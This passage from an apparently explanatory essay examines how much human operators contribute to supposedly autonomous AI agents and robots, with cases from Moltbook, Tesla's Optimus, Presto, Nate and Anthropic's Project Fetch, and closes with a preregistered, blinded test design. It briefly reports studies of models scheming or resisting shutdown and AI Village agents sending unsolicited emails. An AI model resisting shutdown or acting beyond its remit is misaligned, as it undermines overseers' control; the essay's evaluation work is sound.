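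The founding post of Crustafarianism included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", which sounds like somebody's joke. A person may well have written the post or prompted the agent to write it. The owner's instructions to the agent would be much better evidence of whether this happened than the agent's posting times.

### Influence through files and instructions

Later studies looked at what people had written for agents before the agents posted. An OpenClaw agent reads a file called SOUL.md, in which its owner can describe its personality, values and tone. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, all on automatic schedules. Five used the same model and settings and differed only in their SOUL.md files.

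An agent instructed in its file to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one given the personality of an explainer averaged 261. An agent the researchers made argumentative used phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" about 33 times per 100 sentences, compared with 3 for the quiet one. With only one agent of each type, small differences could be due to chance, but these are very large. A person had largely determined how each agent wrote, even though nobody told it what to say in any particular post.

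Moltbook's operators influenced all the agents at once. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instructions and compared behaviour before and after each. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell by 88%. When a new checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%. These comparisons have no control group, and the second covers only four days after the change, so the exact effects are uncertain. But Moltbook could enforce the limits on new agents, and the sudden 88% fall is hard to explain without them.

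The checklist may also explain why about 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, a pattern that seemed to reflect how agents socialise. Until March, the checklist had no step telling agents to look for replies.

You can learn much less about an agent from its public profile than from its private files. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions and found that only 5.8% of posts were a close match, by a standard that 5% of random pairings would meet. This doesn't contradict the SOUL.md experiment, because a profile can be a short slogan that the agent never consults when it writes.

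For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed another 53. About 94% of the survey respondents had changed their agent's setup at some point, and 53% had supplied material of their own. One man had given his agent theology, sects, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology. He said that it then developed themes he had "never explicitly told it". Another owner noticed that his agent kept responding to the same subjects, so he widened its brief from food prices to finance.

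The owners said they chose material, direction and limits rather than writing individual posts. They may have had reason to play down any posts they wrote themselves, and Moltbook's data can't show whether they wrote any. The survey also covered only agents whose output was unusually distinctive, so owners of other agents may have done less.

An owner could write an invented religion into SOUL.md, and the agent could then compose scripture every four hours while the owner sleeps. The agent would be working autonomously, but the religion would be the owner's idea. Even perfect timing analysis would miss that contribution. Separating the owner's ideas from what the agent made of them would require the agent's files and a log of the owner's messages, like the intervention log for the iPhone app.

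### What viewers chose to spread

Most people who heard about Moltbook saw only a few screenshots. 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* that posts repeatedly went viral because some AI users had convinced themselves they were watching an uncontrolled experiment. That belief gave them a reason to share posts about rebellion rather than ones about debugging.

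Li counted keywords and found hostility to humans in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown. The site received nearly 43,000 posts on 31 January, so that share would amount to about 185 hostile posts that day. If viewers were 100 times as likely to share a hostile post as any other, the 43 hostile posts in every 10,000 would be shared as much as 4,300 other posts. The remaining 9,957 posts are not hostile, so about 30% of shares would be of hostile posts. Someone who saw only shared posts would then overestimate the hostility on Moltbook by a factor of about 70, even if agents had written every post without human help.

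Here an audience selects the sample instead of a developer, so no one can report how many posts were passed over. Moltbook's ordinary content was much duller. In the month of data used in *MoltNet*, 57% of posts were standardised messages for trading a digital token, most of them posted during a brief surge in February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 60% of posts received no comments.

Attention can also change what agents and owners do next. 10a Labs found that posts about philosophy or identity drew far more engagement on average than technical ones. Some owners interviewed by Lai and colleagues cared about votes and attention, and an owner who sees a strange post succeed can edit the agent's files to get more like it. *MoltNet* found that agents tended to post more after their most popular post, and that their later posts moved further from their profiles. The paper attributes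 this to social rewards, but owners could have produced the same pattern by adjusting successful agents.

### The AI Village

Viewers of the AI Village, a livestream that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, could influence the agents more directly. Several AI models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a common goal. At first, anyone watching could write in the chat.

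The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. Viewers gave them advice and encouragement but also distracted them with unrelated requests. The total is therefore evidence of what the agents and their audience could do together. It may underestimate what the agents could have done alone if the distractions hindered them more than the advice helped. Some donors presumably heard about the appeal because they were following the experiment, and an agent without a livestream couldn't count on such donors.

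Sage later closed the chat to the public for many of the goals. This removed the help and distractions that came through the chat, so the agents' work in those periods is better evidence of their autonomy. Comparing those periods with earlier ones doesn't show how much viewers had contributed, because Sage also changed the goals and brought in newer models. To measure that, Sage would have to run the same models on the same goal several times with the chat open and several times with it closed. Viewers could still affect the result from outside the chat, for example by donating or by answering an agent's emails.

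## Robots and automated services with people behind them

A Moltbook owner who types a post by hand is doing the agent's job. Companies have done the same on a much larger scale. Their staff have steered robots, typed in restaurant orders and completed online purchases while guests, investors or customers believed a machine was doing the work.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, to investors, analysts and fans at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. The robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources, Tesla employees remotely oversaw many of these interactions and controlled some of the robots' abilities. The robots used AI to walk without outside control.

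Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, didn't mention the remote operators on the webcast, where he said Optimus would be able to babysit children and mow lawns. Guests had a better chance of finding out about the operators. Fortune (2025) quotes one robot as saying, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous", presumably in its operator's words. Even so, Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater wrote afterwards that he had been "fooled".

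According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Musk had asked for the robots about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare their software. That explains why Tesla used operators, but not why Musk didn't mention them in his speech. The event is still evidence that Optimus could walk and that its hands were good enough for an operator to pour a drink with them, though not that its software could have poured one.

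*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) adds a third possibility to teleoperation and autonomy, which is that a robot follows a fixed set of instructions. In October 2025 someone posted a video of Optimus practising martial arts, and Musk replied that the movements were "AI, not tele-operated". If so, nobody was steering the robot, but it could have been either reacting to its opponent or reproducing a sequence it had learned from recordings of a person. The opponent could test this by departing from the routine and seeing whether the robot adjusted.

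Viewers sometimes look for signs of teleoperation in a robot's movements. In a video from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus raised both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell over backwards. Many people concluded that it was copying a remote operator. That is a reasonable guess, but the robot might have learned the gesture in training. Fortune notes that Tesla has trained its robots using workers in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets.

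Some robot makers now label their videos "autonomous", often with the playback speed. This is better than leaving viewers to guess, but viewers still can't tell from the label how many takes the company filmed, or whether a robot shown folding a shirt had practised with that shirt on that table.

### 1X's NEO

The robotics company 1X launched NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, on 28 October 2025. It cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first deliveries were due in 2026. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote that NEO "automates everyday chores" and would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it didn't yet know, owners could schedule a "1X Expert to guide it".

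The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's body while looking through its cameras. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched NEO fold a shirt in two minutes and nearly topple over while closing a dishwasher. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously. 1X gave owners some control over when an expert could connect and what the expert could do.

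Customers could know before they paid for the Neo, 1X's humanoid housekeeping robot, that a stranger might be controlling it. The launch announcement mentioned the operators, though it used the mild word "guide" for controlling every movement, and 1X let a reporter see how the robot worked. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's account and calls the product "nothing but a scam", which is too harsh if it means that 1X hid the operators.

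The blog also expresses doubt that NEO will ever achieve much autonomy. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, argues that recordings of teleoperated chores will train the robot to do them on its own. Robotics laboratories routinely train robots this way, so the general approach is credible. But a video of an operator folding a shirt doesn't show how much progress 1X has made.

### Presto's drive-through orders

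Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. The company told investors that the system "eliminat[es] human order taking" and reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found these statements misleading. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology handled orders. Software turned a driver's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into speech for the driver. The system could not process an order without the worker.

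| Version of Presto Voice | First used | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's technology, Hi Auto | By November 2021 | Some; Presto didn't know in detail |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 | All |
| Presto's more advanced version | June 2023, at a few restaurants | About 70% |

Presto's "non-intervention" rate counted interventions by restaurant staff only. If a worker in Manila typed in the whole order and nobody at the restaurant had to step in, Presto counted it as an order without intervention. A restaurant owner might well want this figure, since it indicates how often the restaurant's own employees are interrupted. But investors wanted to know whether Presto would have to hire more people as it sold more systems, and they could not use the figure to determine that.

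Several executives saw the problem at the time, and in January 2023 one complained that Presto was quoting investors a figure above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was slightly exaggerated, because the software did recognise the speech, which is difficult in a noisy drive-through. By the second half of 2023, the advanced version could complete about three in ten orders without a worker.

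Presto began correcting its claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it wrote that over 70% of orders needed an off-site worker. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most of the others needed a worker for every order. It also disclosed that even its non-intervention rate averaged 85% at restaurants using its own technology. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine after considering the company's poor finances.

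### Nate's shopping app

Nate's case involves demonstrations as well as statistics. Nate made an app that was supposed to buy things from any online shop with one tap, using AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025 the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a court released him on a $250,000 bond. The account below gives the government's allegations, not a court's findings.

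According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to intervene in a purchase. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers. Contract workers were in fact completing nearly all orders by hand. In June 2021, as Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

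*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of workers in a call centre in the Philippines. It also alleges that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. Nate did have data scientists trying to build the AI. In late 2021 it introduced simpler bots that completed some purchases, but only on websites that someone had specifically trained them to use.

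Before one investment fund invested, an employee of the fund successfully used the app to buy something from an online shop. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. It also alleges that he gave engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later.

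An investor using an unlisted email address would have avoided the special treatment, but the purchase would probably still have gone through, because contractors also handled ordinary customers' orders. Testing the speed would have been more revealing. Saniger allegedly told one fund that an order took 10 seconds on average. If 20 workers each needed three minutes per order and someone placed 200 orders at once, the last one would take half an hour. Software could also slow down under that load, so a delay wouldn't prove that people were doing the work, but it would give an investor good reason to ask for the dashboard.

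Nate closed in January 2023, after the technology news site The Information questioned its use of AI. Its investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

### Just Walk Out and Builder.ai

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology is another well-known but less clear-cut story of people posing as AI. It lets customers take goods from a shop without stopping at a till, using cameras and shelf sensors to calculate their bills. In 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped to run it, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 needed human review. Many people retold this as a claim that workers in India had been watching shoppers live and adding up their bills.

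Amazon rejected that description. It said the workers mostly labelled recorded shopping trips to train the system, and checked only the small minority of purchases where the software could not confidently determine what someone had taken. It did not publish the exact share.

The two accounts differ partly over what counts as review. If a worker labels a recording after the customer has received a receipt, the software has decided the bill and the worker is helping improve future versions. If the receipt waits for the worker, a person has done part of the cashier's job. Figures for how many receipts waited and how often workers changed them would settle most of the dispute. Without them, the figure of 700 in 1,000 is evidence that Amazon used a lot of human labour, but not that people produced 70% of the bills.

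Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold app development with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. After it became insolvent in May 2025, a claim spread on social media and then in the press that Natasha was really 700 Indian engineers pretending to be an AI. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and concluded that the claim was false. By their account, hundreds of developers built apps for customers, as they would at any outsourcing firm, while a separate team built AI tools on top of existing language models.

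Former employees have a reason to defend their work, but their account is more plausible. The viral story doesn't explain how engineers could have impersonated a program that was supposed to write code within minutes. The story was easy to believe because the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its work AI did. The better-documented problem in 2025 was that the company had greatly overstated its revenue.

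### The autonomy coefficient

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, proposed a single number for detecting products in which people secretly replace the AI. The coefficient is

α = decisions made by the AI alone / total decisions

and ranges from 0 to 1. A decision still counts as the AI's own if people check it only afterwards or in occasional samples. Mairittha and colleagues consider 0.8 to 1 ideal. If a company markets something as an AI product and α is below 0.5, they classify it as "Human-Instead-of-AI".

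Presto's score depends on which workers are counted. The first version of its own technology scores 0 because a worker entered every order, and the advanced version scores about 0.3. Presto counts only restaurant staff, and by that definition its average was 0.85, within the ideal range.

The result also depends on what counts as a decision. An order in Presto's first version had three steps, and software did two of them, recognising the speech and reading back the confirmation. Counting each step as a decision gives 0.67, well above the threshold, even though the system couldn't take an order without a person.

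The coefficient gives every decision equal weight, so it can also hide how much human labour a product needs. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 cases at one cent each and decides 900 of them alone, while people decide the other 100 at a dollar each. Then α is 0.9, but people account for $100 of the $110 total cost. Mairittha and colleagues recognise this and also apply the label when human costs dominate, but don't specify by how much.

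Before a product can launch, Mairittha and colleagues would require α to reach a target such as 0.8 in two tests, which calculate it differently. The first counts the decisions in which the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold, so an overconfident AI will do well. In the second, a person decides the same cases without seeing the AI's answers, and α is the share on which the person and the AI agree. Hiding the AI's answers is good practice, but a program can still pass without assessing the cases. If the right answer is "approve" in 80% of them, a program that approves everything will agree with a perfect human judge 80% of the time.

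The evidence for the method is one case study of an unnamed product. The original system scored 0.38. Its successor scored 0.45 and failed the tests, then reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The difference between 0.38 and 0.85 doesn't measure how much autonomy increased, because 0.38 is the share of decisions the old system made alone in normal use, while 0.85 is the new system's agreement with people in a trial. Mairittha and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not suit every field and that the method needs testing on many more products.

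*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, proposes a similar ratio. It divides the number of points at which a person must step in by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Leaving out trivial decisions makes the ratio harder to manipulate, though someone must still judge which decisions are consequential. The paper pairs this ratio with the share of runs in which the agent completes its full work cycle, so an agent can't score well merely because nobody helps it when it fails. Neither ratio includes optional help, preparation before the run, or selection afterwards.

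### Blind trials of robot control programs

The person running a test can help a robot even when nobody is teleoperating it. That person places the objects, decides when a failing attempt is over and judges the result. Similarly, the psychology students in Rosenthal and Fode's experiment both handled their rats and scored them.

The Toyota Research Institute dealt with this by not telling evaluators which control program was running. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its researchers tested whether a robot learns a task better if it has first learned many others. They trained a general program on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, many of them from people teleoperating robots. They then trained it further on individual tasks and compared it with programs trained on only one task. The tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to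 coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle.

The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, carefully controlling the starting positions and running the programs in random order. Evaluators also recorded on a form how far the robot got, so that a near miss scored better than no movement, and the team checked how reliable these forms were.

An evaluator's patience can affect a robot's measured success rate. Robots turned the mug upright more often in the real world than in simulation, although simulation is usually easier. The simulator stopped every attempt at a fixed time, while the human evaluators could let a slow robot continue. When the researchers applied the same time limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level to that in simulation. An evaluator who knew which program was new might have unintentionally waited longer for it. Not telling evaluators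 which program is new doesn't stop them from being patient, but it gives them no reason to be more patient with one program than the other.

Running more trials doesn't remove such a bias. The team ran each program 50 times per task and condition. For two programs that each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a difference of less than about 20 points. An evaluator who turned five of one program's roughly 25 failures into successes by waiting longer would raise that program's score by 10 points. With 5,000 trials per program, the standard error would shrink to one point, but the same habit would still add 10.

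The program with broad training did better overall, in both normal and altered conditions. In normal conditions, it was clearly better on two of the three real-world tasks included in its general training, with no clear difference on the third. Because the evaluators were blinded, their hopes for the new method probably don't explain the result. But blinding can fail if a program has a habit, such as freezing at the start, that an experienced evaluator may learn to recognise.

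The trials are much weaker evidence of the robots' absolute competence. The researchers made the tasks hard enough that robots would succeed about half the time, because this makes differences between programs easier to see. They warn that easier starting positions would raise the scores. A blind comparison also can't separate a program's contribution from that of the people who demonstrated the tasks, because every program in the study learned from human demonstrations.

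### Project Fetch

Anthropic measured the human contribution more directly, by giving the same job to people alone, people with an AI model, and a model alone. In August 2025 it asked eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. It divided them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

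The organisers had first checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck on connecting to the robot. The success of the team with Claude was therefore evidence about people and a model working together, and crediting it all to Claude would have been a mistake.

The organisers also helped the team without Claude. That team had believed incorrect advice online and given up on the easiest way to connect to the robot, and the organisers gave it a hint after watching it struggle for a long time. It would probably have taken even longer without the hint, so if anything, the published times understate how much Claude helped.

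In 2026 the company repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and no human team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports the average of three trials.

| Who did the work | Four tasks both human teams completed | Five tasks, including detecting the ball |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| People with Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
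| Opus 4.1 alone | Could not do them | Could not do them |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the faster human team on the first set of tasks and about 22 times as fast on the second. It connected to the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser), wrote a program for driving the robot, tracked the robot's position and detected the ball. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, while the team with Claude had written 10,309.

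The comparison left out two of the original tasks. One was to fetch the ball using the manufacturer's handheld controller, which Claude couldn't hold. The other was for a person to fetch it using the driving program that Claude had written. A researcher confirmed that this program worked, but the researcher didn't time the task.

During the trials a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved Claude's commands and each move to the next task. If every command needed approval, the ratio from *Molecular LLM Agents* could make Claude look completely dependent on people, although approving a sensible command adds almost nothing to the work. The approvals between tasks may have contributed slightly more, because permission to move on indicated that Claude's solution was good enough, as the operator's thanks did after "Innsbruck". Ilie and colleagues don't report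 whether the researcher ever withheld approval.

Even if those approvals helped a little, they can't plausibly explain a nearly twentyfold difference in speed. The choice of human teams matters more, because they were beginners with one day to work and there was only one team of each kind. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude is 20 times as fast as a robotics engineer. No human team used Opus 4.7, so it's unclear whether people would now speed the model up or slow it down.

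Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball, the task the project is named after. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. After some practice, people had managed this by steering the robot manually, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same, given more time and a more elaborate harness.

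## Designing a demonstration that separates the agent from its operators

Few demonstrations include comparisons like those in Project Fetch, which let readers see roughly what people and Claude each contributed. Researchers have published several sets of recommendations that would help, though most are for experiments on AI models rather than product demonstrations. No single set covers every kind of human contribution, but a company could combine them into one test.

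### What researchers recommend

Some of the recommendations would mainly expose the selection of examples. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the lessons of ape language research to studies of "scheming", in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They ask researchers who publish a striking example to say how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They compare a single example to one wrong call by a tennis player that an opponent's serve was out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls would show which.

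Even a success rate can mislead if researchers tried many set-ups and reported only one. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this by testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, five questions and several other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do, no effect, or the opposite effect. A researcher could have defended any of these set-ups and published whichever result they preferred.

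Psychologists adopted preregistration after similar problems came to light. When a large project repeated published psychology studies, 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. Before collecting data, researchers who follow Vaccaro's preregistration template for AI agents publish the exact model version, full prompts, retry limit and rules for excluding runs. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they have already tried. Under similar rules, Sakana's team would probably have had to say how many manuscripts it chose from.

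The economist John Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make the problem worse, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Vaccaro's argument is convincing for short experiments. The price of a $1,000 App Store submission already limits retries, but its developers can still rehearse the cheap parts as often as they like.

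People can also cause a behaviour through the scenario they write. In some scheming studies, researchers give a model a goal, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes carries on. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with the same conflict but a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over dessert, its wavering over the shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which later investigators traced much of a model's apparent resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

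Gupta and colleagues want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a model does something, that the behaviour affects anyone, or that they know its cause. A claim about the cause requires an intervention, such as removing the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes. By this standard, a company that says its agent succeeded without relying on the operator needs to show what happens when the operator is absent.

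Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with help given during a run. Besides recording interventions and publishing logs, they recommend defining the ability under test, holding rehearsals, monitoring the agent in real time and reporting costs. Almost every comparable project they surveyed lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside ability. They think people disagreed so sharply about Carlini's compiler partly because it was unclear whether he was testing the agent's ability to work unsupervised for long periods or the quality of the software. Rehearsals help developers find faults in the harness, but developers also learn about the task from them, as Zhang did from Gemini's first Pokémon game. Developers should therefore rehearse on tasks that won't appear in the test.

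None of this would stop unconscious cueing. A company could preregister a test, log it and publish every result while an operator who knew the answers unintentionally steered the agent throughout. Researchers who study animals have more experience with this problem, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers should adopt their methods. That means looking for simpler explanations of both success, such as a cue from the handler, and failure, such as a test that doesn't suit the subject.

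### A combined protocol

Suppose a company sells an agent that corrects bookkeeping errors. Each task gives the agent a small firm's accounts with one planted error, which it must find and correct without changing anything else.

The company first writes down its claim that the agent, with the company's harness, can do the task without human help. It also states what result would count against the claim, such as a success rate below 60% with no operator. Without a figure set in advance, the company could call almost any result a success.

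Next, it fixes the tasks and the stopping rules. An outside accountant prepares 40 sets of books, draws ten at random for the test and releases some of the others for rehearsals, so the company can't pick the books its agent handles best. Each run ends when the agent submits its correction or after two hours, so nobody can give a promising run more time, as the evaluators of Toyota's robots could. The plan specifies 300 runs, and the company can't add more if the result looks close. If a computer crashes, someone who doesn't know which condition is being tested uses a rule in the plan to decide whether to repeat the run.

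The company then publishes the plan. As Vaccaro acknowledges, a dishonest researcher can run a test privately and register it afterwards. Disclosing earlier trials makes such a lie riskier but doesn't prevent it. The outside accountant guards against this better by keeping the ten sets of books until the test begins.

Fixed plans don't suit exploration well, because a team with a new agent may not know which tasks are worth testing, and unplanned trials can produce the most interesting results. Vaccaro accepts such work if researchers label it as exploratory, as do Gupta and colleagues. Vaccaro also allows plans with stages if the team sets the rules for changing course beforehand. For example, a team could plan to switch to a harder set of tasks if the agent solves more than 90% of the pilot tasks. The bookkeeping company could experiment freely for a month, publish a surprising success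 as exploratory, and then test it on books the agent hasn't seen.

Summerfield and colleagues concede that running every possible control could delay a study until newer models have made it less useful. They think researchers should sometimes publish early, but that the field currently puts too much weight on speed. Preregistering a plan takes little time compared with 300 runs, so delay is a better reason to leave out extra conditions than to skip preregistration.

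Before the first run, the company freezes the harness, including the model version, prompts and tools. It can publish a hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. If a serious bug turns up halfway through, the company fixes it and restarts the whole test. A model's provider may update it without changing its name, so the company mixes the runs from different conditions in random order, which makes an update likely to affect all the conditions about equally. The company also clears the agent's memory after every run. Otherwise, an agent that is supposed to be working alone could find the answer in notes from a run with an informed operator.

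Several people take turns as operator. For each set of books, only some operators, chosen at random, learn where the error is. All of them follow the same rules about what they may do, and they communicate with the agent only by typing in a logged window.

When only a specialist would recognise a dangerous or pointless step, the operator can be someone who knows the field but not the answer. An accountant can supervise the bookkeeping agent without having seen the answer key, and Kirgis and colleagues showed that it is possible to find research questions whose answers aren't public. If safety requires someone who knows the answer, that person can be allowed to stop a run but not to advise the agent.

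A harder problem is that a good accountant may find the error while watching and become an informed operator. The company can ask operators to write down their best guess at the error before each message they send, then check whether the agent's successes tend to follow messages from operators who had already found it.

A scripted operator is a program that sends replies written before the test, such as "use your own judgement", according to fixed rules about timing. It can't react to a wrong answer, so it can't ask "are you sure?" only when the agent is wrong. But it also can't answer a reasonable question, such as which currency the firm uses, and may make the agent look less useful than it is. An AI model in the operator's role would be more flexible, but the company would have to keep the correct answers from it too.

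The company logs every run and every human action, in the same detail as the intervention log for the iPhone app. Real accounts contain salaries and bank details, so publishing the logs could expose private data. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the logs from one of their experiments because the human researchers' paper on the same question wasn't yet public. Invented accounts avoid the privacy problem, though they may be tidier than real ones. If the test needs real accounts, an independent reviewer can read the complete logs and publish the number and kinds of interventions, removing private details from any extracts. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, which is better than having to trust the company.

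Real-time monitoring can prevent harm that a log would only record. Kapoor and colleagues recommend it partly because agents in the AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. But if the monitor warns or corrects the agent, the log should include that as an intervention.

To find out what the operators contribute, the company does an ablation of the human helper, with 100 runs using an informed operator, 100 using a blind operator and 100 using no operator. Each set of books appears ten times in each condition, and everything else stays the same. If an agent working alone asks a question, nobody answers.

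Graders then receive the corrected books under random codes, so they can't tell which condition produced them. Here they only need to compare the books with the answer key, but many tasks require judgement. Gupta and colleagues regraded the same set of model outputs with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also examined a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% agreement with human graders, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge them. The company should therefore specify the grading rules in its plan and have people check a sample of any grades given by AI.

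Blind graders can still be poor graders. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This is partly why Kirgis and colleagues used experts who weren't blinded. A test with several conditions can combine expert grading with blinding, because the experts can know that every run used an agent without knowing which runs also had an operator.

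Grading errors can distort the results even when graders are blinded. If graders misjudge one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true difference of 31 percentage points between two conditions will appear as about 25.

Finally, the company publishes all 300 results, including crashes and repeats. The outside accountant keeps a copy and can publish it if the company doesn't. The report should also include costs and the operators' time. If an operator spends 20 minutes on each run, 100 runs take more than 33 hours of skilled work.

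### The results of 300 runs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 72 of 100 runs with an informed operator, 41 of 100 with a blind operator and 35 of 100 with no operator.

The difference between informed and blind operators is 31 percentage points. If every run is independent, its standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100), or about 6.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 13 points, so the interval runs from 18 to 44 points. Intervals for the other comparisons are calculated the same way.

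| Comparison | Difference in points | Simple 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed operator and blind operator | 31 | 18 to 44 | The effect of the operator knowing the answer |
| Blind operator and no operator | 6 | −7 to 19 | The effect of having a competent person present |
| Informed operator and no operator | 37 | 24 to 50 | The operator's total effect |

These intervals are probably too narrow for a customer, because the 100 runs in each condition used only ten sets of books. Runs on the same books are not independent tests of bookkeeping, since a hint that is very useful for one set will probably help in most of the runs on that set.

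Suppose that knowing the answer added six successes out of ten on five of the sets, one on a sixth and none on the other four. The average gain is still 3.1 out of ten, or 31 points, but the standard deviation across sets is about 3.07 successes. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.97 successes, or 9.7 points. With only ten sets, the correct multiplier is 2.26 rather than 1.96, so the interval becomes 9 to 53 points.

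The simple interval is adequate if the question is only how much operators' knowledge helps on these ten sets, but a customer wants to know about books that weren't in the test. Running the same ten sets another thousand times would measure the effect on them very precisely but would add little information about an eleventh. Using 100 different sets once in each condition would be better. Using several operators would also be better, as with the students in Rosenthal and Fode's rat experiment, because if one person gave all the hints, the result might depend on that person's skill.

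The informed operators were chosen at random, so the 31 points measure the effect of their knowledge rather than their skill. The figure doesn't show how that knowledge reached the agent. Operators may have given hints, asked "are you sure?" at the right moments, or restarted the agent when it looked in the wrong place. The logs can help distinguish these possibilities.

The 6-point difference between a blind operator and none could easily be due to chance, but a blind operator may still help, since the interval extends to 19 points. The company would need about 1,000 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point effect.

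The agent's 35% success rate without an operator falls well short of the company's 60%, so the claim fails. The 35% also depends on both the model and this harness. To find out what the model can do alone, the company would need a fourth condition with a plain harness.

If the operators never turned a success into a failure, about 37 of the 72 successes in the informed runs needed an operator and 35 would have happened anyway. But no one can tell from the outcomes which successes needed an operator, or how the agent and operators divided the work within a run, and a film of any of the 72 could look equally impressive. The results therefore don't support the claim that the agent did about half the work, even though 35 is roughly half of 72.

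### Could Hans and his questioner add together?

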